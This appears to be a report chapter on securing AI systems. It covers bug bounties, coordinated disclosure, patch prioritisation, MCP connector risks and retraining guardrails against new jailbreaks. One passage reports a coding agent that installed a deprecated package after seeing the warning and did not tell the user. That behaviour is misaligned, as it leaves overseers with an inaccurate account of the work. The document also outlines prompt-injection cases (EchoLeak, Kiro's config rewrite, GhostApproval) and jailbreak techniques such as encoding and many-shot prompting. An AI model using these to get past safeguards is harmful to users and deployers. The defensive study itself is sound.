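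A change in the system is a better trigger for an audit than a fixed schedule. A new model version calls for another round of adversarial testing, broken down by the kinds of harm that matter to the deployer. A new tool or data source calls for another review of the threat model and permissions, even if the AI model is the same. A newly published attack may justify a short test of that attack alone. A full annual audit is still useful for catching small changes that nobody thought worth testing.

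Cost limits how far anyone can follow this advice. Franco planned a third kind of attack against Fable 5.1 but abandoned it when the budget for model use ran out. A small deployer can't run thousands of attempts after every update and will depend largely on the provider's tests. It can at least ask the provider to announce model changes in advance, and after each change it can repeat a few dozen saved attacks on its own assistant.

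### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. Rewards for flaws in ordinary software have become large. OpenAI now pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The larger figure is OpenAI's example of what a researcher could earn, and nobody has received it yet, as Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out.

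Companies are much less willing to pay for flaws in a model's behaviour. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI flaws specifically. Ten of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection accepted reports of it, compared with three of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks. Vendors that excluded AI flaws mostly said that the model was behaving as expected or that they saw no real harm, and some said that they couldn't reproduce or fix such flaws. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing it fully "may be completely infeasible".

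The newer programmes make the same division. The public bounty for safety flaws that OpenAI (2026) opened in March included prompt injections that make an agent leak data or do something harmful, but excluded jailbreaks. The injection has to work at least half the time. This spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but the threshold is too high for attacks by email. An email that works on one assistant in ten doesn't qualify, yet an attacker who sends it to a thousand users can expect a hundred successes.

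OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions, through private programmes that focus on biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a reward for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five test questions in a fresh chat without setting off its moderation. In July OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and gives testers free access to a model with the current filters. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

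Both biology programmes require a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's, researchers need the company's permission to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Secrecy makes sense when a jailbreak might also work on a competitor's model, but the competitor may then never learn of it. Outsiders also cannot judge how much these programmes find unless the companies publish results.

Bounties also attract bad reports. Curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its programme in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, some of them AI-generated, according to Clubic. CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) describes the same worry at a July forum on finding vulnerabilities with AI, for which more than 700 people registered. Bounty programmes usually respond by demanding proof. Anthropic's software bounty pays only for reports with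 enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and OpenAI adds a bonus for a reliable demonstration. This is a sensible filter for bugs in code, but for flaws in a model it favours those that appear every time over those that appear only sometimes.

### Coordinated disclosure and safe harbour

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells the vendor about a flaw, and nobody publishes the details until the vendor has had an agreed period, often 90 days, to fix it. This gives the vendor a head start on attackers, which it can lose if the details leak, as they did with PHP2Shell. When several vendors share a flaw, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert them all.

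AI researchers have no equally settled routine for reporting flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most identified the model only by name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the reporter used a website, a programming interface or somebody else's app. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models therefore has to find and fill in five forms.

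FLARE-AI is their alternative, an open-source form with six required fields that can send one report to many developers, coordinators and incident databases. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and other researchers. According to Piao and colleagues, that proposal called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives an example of such a relay, in which Meta could subscribe to every report tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model.

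The designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they haven't yet measured whether the form leads to faster repairs. Each additional recipient of an unfixed jailbreak also increases the risk that it will leak. FLARE-AI lets the reporter choose the recipients and keeps no central copy that thieves could target, but it doesn't protect the recipients' own mailboxes.

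Researchers also need to know that a report won't get them sued. Testing a model's defences often breaks the product's terms of use and sometimes comes close to what computer-misuse laws forbid. In a safe-harbour clause, a vendor promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and in 18% of the others.

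The promise binds only the vendor that makes it, so it can't protect a researcher from a third party whose data turns up in the test. It also can't make illegal material legal to hold. If an image model produces sexual images of children, even keeping the output as evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI therefore asks about such material at the start and directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

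### Why model flaws fit the CVE system badly

A CVE entry normally names a product and the affected versions, so users can check whether they need to update. Such an entry is hard to write for a jailbreak because the behaviour arises from the weights, the system prompt and the guardrail together, and a provider can change any of them without announcing a new version. Jailbreaks can also be hard to reproduce. If an attack works four times in ten, one failed attempt doesn't show that the flaw is gone. One jailbreak may also work on many companies' models, and it isn't clear whether it should then have one entry or many.

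NVIDIA argues that a CVE entry for an individual model is usually a mistake, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load the model. NVIDIA has an interest in this view because it publishes models, but the EchoLeak flaw largely supports it. EchoLeak could get an entry because a particular product leaked confidential data. The argument is less useful for a jailbreak that works on many models. Without a common identifier, two security teams may struggle to tell whether they are discussing the same jailbreak.

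Companies also differ in whether they request CVE numbers for flaws on their own servers. OpenAI generally doesn't, while Microsoft has for Copilot flaws that customers could do nothing about. A company with more CVE entries may therefore just be more willing to publish them.

### Audits under the law

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, the audits apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

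These audits check whether the developer meets its duties under the act, which include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could pass even if its latest model were easier to jailbreak than the one before. The audits are yearly, but the act also requires a transparency report before each release of a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. This partly makes up for the time between audits, though a point release may not count as a substantial modification.

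In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI, CIO Dive reports. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, and SB 813 covers how outside organisations may assess AI systems. Under the June text of AB 1405, as summarised by CalMatters, an auditor can lose its place on the registry for punishing an employee for whistleblowing. A voluntary White House accord that large AI companies signed the same month also provides for outside auditors.

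## Patching the software around the model

The ordinary code in an AI system includes the inference server (which loads the model's weights and answers requests), the agent framework, the connectors that link the agent to mailboxes and databases, and hundreds of libraries. When an audit or outside report reveals a flaw in this code, an engineer can usually remove it for good. It is harder to install each fix on every affected machine while new flaws keep appearing.

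NIST's guide to patching is Special Publication 800-40, whose fourth revision appeared in 2022. It describes patching as preventive maintenance, a normal part of running software that an organisation should plan for.

### The steps of patching

Patching starts with an inventory. A law firm that hosts its own email assistant would list the inference server, the agent framework, every connector and the libraries they load, each with its exact version and a person responsible for it. The list should also record which parts strangers can reach over the internet and which credentials each part holds, to help the firm decide what to fix first.

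Next, someone has to read the advisories, which come from vendors, the CVE catalogue and the pages where open-source maintainers announce fixes. A scanner can compare the inventory with the catalogue, but not every AI company requests CVE entries, so the firm also has to follow each supplier's announcements.

After ranking the flaws, the firm chooses a response to each, usually installing the patch. If no patch exists, or installing it would take too long, the firm can temporarily block attacks by disabling a connector, withdrawing its credentials or taking a server off the internet. NIST also allows an organisation to accept a small risk, transfer some of the risk through insurance, or avoid it by removing the software.

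The team must then check that the fix is running. A server can keep the old code in memory until someone restarts it, and a new machine built from an old template brings the flaw back.

Patching deadlines depend on how exposed a system is. 2024 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends installing updates within five days for internet-facing services, seven for operating systems and applications, and 14 for internal systems. In the United States, a 2021 CISA directive gave federal agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers tried PHP2Shell within hours, so these deadlines suit only routine patching. NIST recommends separate emergency plans depending on whether a patch exists.

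Some machines will miss the deadline, perhaps because the patch breaks a program the firm depends on. Each exception should state the reason, who accepted the risk and the safeguards in the meantime. It should also have an expiry date, because temporary safeguards easily become permanent without one.

### Ranking flaws by more than severity

Few organisations can fix every vulnerability at once, and the number needing fixes grew in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVE entries in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October, its highest monthly total so far, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*.

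Severity scores are one of the three main kinds of information security teams use to rank flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs a login or a user's click, and how much harm it does. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. The base score, which advisories usually quote, is the same for every organisation and does not reflect whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

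The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from the industry body FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Once a flaw is on a list of flaws known to have been exploited, such as CISA's, a low EPSS score no longer matters.

Suppose the law firm learns of three flaws on the same morning (all invented):

| Flaw in | CVSS | EPSS | Known exploitation | Who can reach it |
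|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library in the inference server | 9.8 | 0.3% | No | Only the assistant, on an internal network |
| The calendar connector | 8.1 | 40% | No | Anyone on the internet; it holds staff credentials |
| The notebook server | 6.5 | 25% | Yes | Anyone on the internet |

The firm should patch the notebook or take it offline that day, because attackers are already exploiting its flaw and can reach the server, even though the flaw is the least severe of the three. The connector comes next, within the five days allowed for internet-facing services. The library has the most severe flaw but can wait for the next routine update.

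Multiplying severity by probability is a poor way to combine the scores, because it ignores the known attacks and would put the connector ahead of the notebook. CVSS scores also don't measure losses, and a flaw that scores 8 doesn't cause twice the loss of one that scores 4.

The library belongs last on the list only if strangers can't reach it. This needs checking in an AI system, because the assistant passes the text of strangers' emails to the inference server. If the flaw is in code that handles this text, an attacker could exploit it by email, and the library would move up the list.

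Severity ratings can also be wrong, especially when a model assigns them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings of flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers of the affected software gave those ratings to only 51.3%. A team that sorted its work by the model's ratings would have put almost everything at the top. EPSS scores only flaws with a CVE entry, so the team has to judge for itself who can reach any other flaw and what an attacker would gain.

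### EchoLeak and the division of repair work

Organisations using Microsoft 365 Copilot had nothing to install to fix the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711), but they still had work to do. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and only Microsoft could correct the faulty filter and approved list on its servers. A law firm's patching records could therefore have shown the flaw as closed from the day Microsoft announced it.

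The firm still controlled how much an attacker could take, because it decided which files each user, and therefore Copilot, could open. A deployer can narrow those permissions and, where the product allows it, keep the most sensitive files out of Copilot's searches. These changes would have limited the damage from EchoLeak and its 2026 sequel, ReLeak, though they couldn't have repaired EchoLeak itself.

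Providers and developers sometimes disagree about who should make a repair. Many assistants reach their tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are connectors that follow a standard Anthropic developed. The security company OX Security found that anyone who could set the command that starts a connector could run any command on the host machine, even if the connector failed to start. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic called this expected behaviour, because the user has to approve the change, and held developers responsible for securing what they build. OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers can't each find and fix a weakness in the official code. Its own researchers had needed more than 30 separate disclosures, which produced ten CVE entries.

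Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the person approving the command owns the machine and understands the request. It is weaker for online services, where the user who supplies the command may be a stranger. OX Security had run commands on six companies' live services.

Approval can also fail on a developer's own computer. In a flaw that the security company Wiz named GhostApproval, coding assistants asked permission to edit a harmless-looking file that was actually a link to a sensitive one. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, although newer versions of its Claude Code check where such links lead. When one vendor patches a flaw, a deployer can't assume that other vendors will consider it a flaw.

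### Connectors that change and connectors that never do

Careful administrators pin each connector to one exact version so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a pinned connector at the security company Corelight that ran with 15 different sets of libraries in five weeks. Its launcher kept the connector's own version fixed but fetched the libraries again whenever it rebuilt the installation, and 23 of the 69 packages changed. The workstation's connectors had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and a malicious release of any one library would have had access too.

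Corelight then froze five connectors by installing them from a complete list of exact library versions with checksums. Over two weeks, the connectors started 457 times without any change. But frozen software doesn't receive security fixes. When the team froze one connector, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. James Lagermann, who led the work, checks the connectors he maintains every night and updates any vulnerable one the next morning. This combines stable versions with security fixes, as long as someone keeps doing it.

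Pinning also depends on the agent to enforce it. In May 2026 the security company AIR found that four coding agents did not check that the plugin version they fetched was the pinned one, so an attacker could substitute other code. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic had patched Claude Code and OpenAI had patched Codex, but Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot. Google had retired its Gemini CLI instead of patching it, so existing installations will stay vulnerable. A company that used all four therefore had to update Claude Code and Codex, restrict Copilot and remove Gemini CLI.

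Coding agents add a further problem because they may choose an outdated package when a developer asks them to set up a connector for a service. The security company Glow Labs examined transcripts of sessions in which agents had installed or suggested an outdated connector. In 98% of them, the package name seems to have come from the model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes an agent that chose an old reference version from an archived repository instead of GitHub's own maintained connector. The pattern appeared with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

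Glow Labs looked only at sessions with an outdated connector, so the 98% doesn't show how often agents choose badly. The installations still matter because the old connectors have four high-severity flaws that nobody will fix. The worst lets a prompt injection turn permission to browse the web into the ability to run any command on the developer's machine. The maintainers responded to Glow Labs' report by saying they had archived the repository in May 2025. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses these flaws.

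Developers and automated systems have downloaded the outdated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. One computer can account for many downloads, so the number of affected computers is probably far smaller. Security teams may have trouble counting these computers because the connectors don't appear in lists of installed applications or project dependencies, and the four flaws have no CVE entries for a scanner to match.

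Asking the agent to check first isn't reliable. In one session it looked the package up, received a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user. Retraining the model would update the package names it learned, but Glow's researcher Nadav Claude Cohen thinks this is too expensive to expect. He points to a check, already supported by many coding agents, that runs before the agent's command and blocks packages on a list. This is safer than relying on the agent's judgement, but someone has to keep the list current.

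Popularity can't replace such a list, since five of the outdated packages were among the hundred most downloaded MCP packages. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 connectors, also found that none of popularity, recent activity or a verification badge reliably indicated security.

### Fixes that leave the flaw open

A vendor's patch may not fully fix a vulnerability. The agent in Kiro, an AWS programming tool, could edit the file that lists which outside tools to start. If the agent read hidden instructions on a web page, it could add an attacker's program to the file, and Kiro would then run it. A researcher demonstrated this kind of attack on the day Kiro was released in July 2025, and AWS responded by requiring the developer's approval before the agent changed the file.

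That requirement applied only in Kiro's supervised mode. In the default mode, the agent could still edit the file on its own. The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer found the gap and told AWS in February 2026. Kiro sometimes asked for approval, but it loaded the changed file whatever the developer answered. AWS patched the tool again but issued no CVE entry for either fix, so anyone relying on the CVE catalogue would have missed both the original flaw and the fact that the first fix failed.

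The underlying fault was that the agent could change its own permissions, but the first patch addressed only the demonstrated attack in one mode. Engineers are more likely to find such gaps if they write down the rule the patch should enforce ("the agent can never change this file without approval") and then try to break that rule in every mode.

A patch can also fix the wrong bug. The network equipment maker Zyxel released a patch for a flaw in its switches that attackers were reportedly exploiting. Help Net Security reports that the security company Binarly found the patch fixed a different bug from the one the exploit used, so owners who had installed the patch on time were still open to the attack.

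### Patches written by AI

AI systems can now write many patches themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched real open-source projects, without human help, for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. Together, the systems found 54 and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code and wrote patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

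Google DeepMind announced its own repair agent, CodeMender, two months later and reported that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in half a year. CodeMender traces a flaw to its cause with debugging tools, changes the code and runs the project's tests, and a second model looks for unintended differences between the old and new versions. Google's researchers still reviewed every patch before submitting it. A person also has to approve each patch in Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for companies scanning their own code, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

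Automatic repair systems typically accept a patch if the known exploit stops working and the program's existing tests still pass. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) tested three of these systems on 209 flaws from 20 projects and found that more than 40% of the patches that passed both checks failed additional tests that human developers had written for their own fixes. A patch that fails these tests isn't ready for release, though it may still keep attackers out, because some of the tests check details of how the developers wanted the program to behave.

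A repair can also introduce a new flaw. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) examined fixes for ordinary bugs and found that Llama 3.3, used without an agent's tools, introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better, so the ratio is a poor guide to current tools.

Error rates like these limit how much time AI can save. If 100 patches pass the automatic checks but 40 are faulty, someone who understands the program has to study all 100 to find them.

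Reviewing is quickest when the code's owner is also the one using the AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that ChatGPT Work found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes and took another hour to address them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Fixing the issues took about four times as long as finding them, even on a small site whose owner needed nobody else's agreement.

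### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers could do so with models like Mythos Preview. It gives the model to partner companies and also searches open-source projects itself. Anthropic passes candidate flaws to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. It also sends some unreviewed findings directly to maintainers, including those who ask for them.

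The table compares Anthropic's figures from May and November. The May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and, for patches, from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
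|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including unreviewed findings | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those months, reported flaws grew by roughly 150 a week and patches by 23 a week.

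Confirmed flaws wait in a second queue before they are reported. By November, the firms had passed only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws to maintainers, a delay Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. Some of the rest may never need a report, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines confirmed flaws to include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

Maintainers are understandably slow, because they have to decide whether a report describes a real danger in their program, find a fix that doesn't break other people's software, and publish a new version. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks and said that some maintainers had asked for reports to arrive more slowly. They were also dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from elsewhere. Security reports to curl, the data-transfer tool, had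 doubled in a year, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

The same Anthropic report shows that repair can be much faster inside a company. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that these companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers to accept a report. Mozilla, which pays engineers to work on its Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

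Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has been the project's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, including 15 new fixes since September. The dashboard, however, shows patches rising from 421 to 629 over about the same period. Garrity's list of 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic also suggests that the ledger is incomplete. He is right that Anthropic's records are inconsistent, but the ledger's total is a poor measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

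He also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. But attackers exploit few flaws of any origin, and the project's purpose was to find these before attackers did.

His criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and sort through them on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had agreed to take them in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 in Garrity's count, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were undecided. Results from one project can't disprove the outside firms' 94% confirmation rate, especially as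 curl has had years of expert scrutiny. But each false report still took time that a maintainer could have spent repairing a real flaw.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90, or sooner if a patch comes out. The deadline is seven days for flaws under active attack. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for an extension, and Anthropic will include a candidate patch in its report when its tools produce one.

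Shorter deadlines make sense if other people's models can find the same flaws, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But they also increase the risk that details become public while the software is still unpatched. If ten reports of serious flaws arrive together, a project that can repair two a month will miss the 30-day deadline on most of them. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. That would help, but it would leave more flaws waiting in Anthropic's own queue.

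## Updating filters and models against new attacks

Most guardrails are models, so a team can't repair them the way it patches ordinary code. When a new jailbreak gets past a guardrail or the main model, the team has to change that model's behaviour indirectly, by giving it new instructions or training it on new examples.

Teams can choose from four kinds of repair. The quicker ones change little and are easy for attackers to get around, while the slower ones make deeper changes but can break something that worked before.

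| Repair | What goes in | What changes | Typical time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule or prompt text | A few examples of the attack | A list of blocked patterns, or the instructions a model receives | Minutes to hours | Reworded attacks |
| Retrained guardrail | Thousands of harmful and harmless examples | The filter's weights | Hours to days | Attacks nobody has noticed, and languages the examples cover badly |
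| Small add-on to the model | Answers from a safer model | A few extra numbers loaded with the model | Hours | Attacks that also work on the safer model |
| Retrained model | One example to tens of thousands | The model's weights | Minutes to a day for a small model, and often months between major releases of a large one | Attacks outside the training examples, sometimes including ones the old version resisted |

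A deployer without the model's weights can use only the first two, unless the provider offers a fine-tuning service for some kinds of retraining.

### Rapid response

In November 2024, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic test of fixing jailbreaks as they appear, like software flaws. Researchers had been breaking even the best new defences within hours of release, so the team proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole class after seeing only a few examples, rather than looking for a filter that resists everything.

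One example of a jailbreak is too little to train on, so Peng and colleagues had a language model write variants of it. The model reads a successful jailbreak, summarises the trick, and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 variants for each type of attack.

They tested the idea on three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), each behind the same input filter, against six types of attack. In two of these, a second model attacks by either rewriting one prompt until it works or steering a conversation slowly towards the forbidden subject. The other four are hiding the request in a task such as completing a Python script, asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing, filling the prompt with examples of a model complying, and encoding the request. Each type also had an altered version that the defence had not seen. For example, a defence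 that had learned from a Caesar cipher was tested on Morse code.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples:

- A language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one.
- A language model writes a short defensive instruction, which the system adds to the end of every user's prompt.
- The filter receives the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt, as examples to compare it with.
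- A simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts, using numerical summaries of their meaning.
- The filter itself goes through further training on the attacks, the variants and harmless prompts.

Retraining the filter worked best. After one observed example of each attack type, retraining cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same types and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. The text patterns also cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the original attacks, but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones, as one would expect of rules that match wording.

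After the filter was retrained on only the observed examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting original and altered versions together. Adding 1,000 variants per type reduced this to about 1.3%. The defensive instruction worked better than both the text patterns and the retrained filter when there were no variants, but adding variants hardly improved it. A team could therefore add such an instruction first and rely on it while preparing the variants and retraining the filter.

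All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, and the retrained filter added the fewest refusals. The test probably understates the filter's increase slightly, because the harmless prompts in its training came from the same collection of real user questions that Peng and colleagues used to count refusals. They acknowledge that this may partly explain the filter's result.

Peng and colleagues' approach assumes that a slower check, such as a large model or a human reviewer, can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it. In their experiment, they used a classifier for this check and treated its verdicts as correct. The large factors they report therefore describe what happens once a team has a working example of an attack, and don't show how long the team would take to find one.

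### Updating without training

Some guardrails can adapt to new attacks without retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares each prompt with a collection of known jailbreaks, and then with summaries of attack techniques drawn from research papers. It also checks the main model's answers against a collection of answers that past jailbreaks produced. If a prompt passes the first check but the answer fails the second, the system saves the prompt so that it can recognise similar ones later.

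The system detected 3.3% of attacks when it started without its collections, and 80% after about 90 attack prompts. This shows how fast an empty collection becomes useful. Recognising a new technique when the collection is already full of old ones is harder. With full collections, the system detected 93% to 94% of attacks on three older, weakly protected models, compared with 69% to 73% for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

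The system can save a missed attack only if its second check, which examines the output, recognises it. A new jailbreak whose answer looks harmless is therefore not added to the collection. Stored examples also tend to generalise poorly to variants, according to developers at the security company Sangfor, who chose retraining for their competing system instead.

### Sangfor's automated retraining

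Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its commercial guardrail mainly through SESG (self-evolving safety guardrails). Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built SESG, published its design and results in August in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Two of them work at Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there.

The guardrail is a small model (1.7 billion weights) that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless and gives a reason. Before SESG, Sangfor's staff found each new attack, labelled examples by hand and retrained the model. This took a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, and they could handle three or four threats a month.

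A round of updating starts when staff confirm one of two kinds of failure. The first is a new jailbreak technique, such as rewriting a harmful request in classical Chinese. Staff collect these by hand from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because the techniques vary too much for reliable automatic detection. The second is a harmful subject that the guardrail wasn't trained to recognise. Customers report most of these. For instance, a bank might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling.

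SESG also searches for new subjects itself. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x), that represents its meaning, and finds the ten most similar conversations x′ in the training data. The novelty score is the average distance to those ten:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a conversation about a familiar subject scores close to 0. SESG keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data. It groups similar ones and passes a group to staff once it reaches 30 conversations. Staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

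The grouping is necessary because the score alone would flag about one in a hundred ordinary conversations, or 10,000 a day on a service that handles a million. But it also means that this method would not alert staff to an attack that targets a handful of people and involves fewer than 30 messages.

Staff supply a description of the failure and at least 30 examples, and several language models use these to write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful and half harmless. If the failure is a jailbreak technique, the models first work out the rules it uses to disguise requests, such as the archaic words and different sentence structure of classical Chinese. They then apply those rules to ordinary requests that Sangfor has already labelled, and each request keeps its label.

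Without harmless samples, every piece of classical Chinese in the training data would be harmful, and the guardrail would learn to block classical Chinese itself. For a new subject, the harmless samples stay on the same topic as the harmful ones, so requests for help with gambling sit beside requests for material that discourages it. The guardrail then has to learn to identify what the person wants, because the topic alone doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

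Another part of SESG checks the samples and sends bad ones back for rewriting. It looks for wrong labels and, for jailbreaks, makes sure the disguise appears across all ten of Sangfor's harm categories.

**Selecting what to train on.** The guardrail currently in use then judges every sample eight times. A sample counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once, or if the guardrail's average confidence is 80% or less. SESG keeps all the hard samples and adds some easy ones. It adds up to half as many easy samples as hard ones for the class the guardrail handles better (harmful or harmless), and up to a quarter as many for the other class.

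The uneven proportions are meant to correct a guardrail's tendency to repeat the same kind of mistake on an unfamiliar threat. Sangfor's original version, for example, caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests but blocked 67% of harmless role-play. Training on the hard samples alone led the guardrail to overcorrect, wrongly blocking 8.8% of harmless messages about gambling, compared with 1.5% when the easy samples were included.

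Ming and colleagues claim somewhat more for these proportions than their results support. Training on all 4,000 samples worked about as well in both rounds they examined, and swapping the two proportions clearly worsened results only in the gambling round. The more certain benefit is a smaller training set. They kept 2,740 of the 4,000 samples in the gambling round, which saves computing time in that round and every later one.

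SESG trains each new guardrail from the original base model, rather than from the guardrail in use, on the samples it has kept from every round. This preserves the lessons of earlier rounds, and if a round goes badly, engineers can discard the result without carrying its errors into the next version. The new guardrail goes into service only after passing tests on both the new threat and earlier ones.

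### How well SESG works

A normal round takes about 16 hours. Staff spend two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples, the language models take about five to write the samples, checking and selecting the samples takes three, and training on eight high-end processors takes six. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed an extra stage of corrective training, which brought the total to 24 hours. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

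These hours don't include the time taken to notice the threat or the review before release. Ming and colleagues say these two steps, rather than engineering work, now determine how fast the guardrail improves.

From April to June 2026, Sangfor encountered 15 new threats, and SESG resolved 14 of them without staff taking over. The other was an attack in a language with little training text. SESG failed on it twice because the models that write its samples are weak in such languages, and then handed the case to staff. Attackers can choose which language to write in, so they could cause this failure more often than once in 15 attacks.

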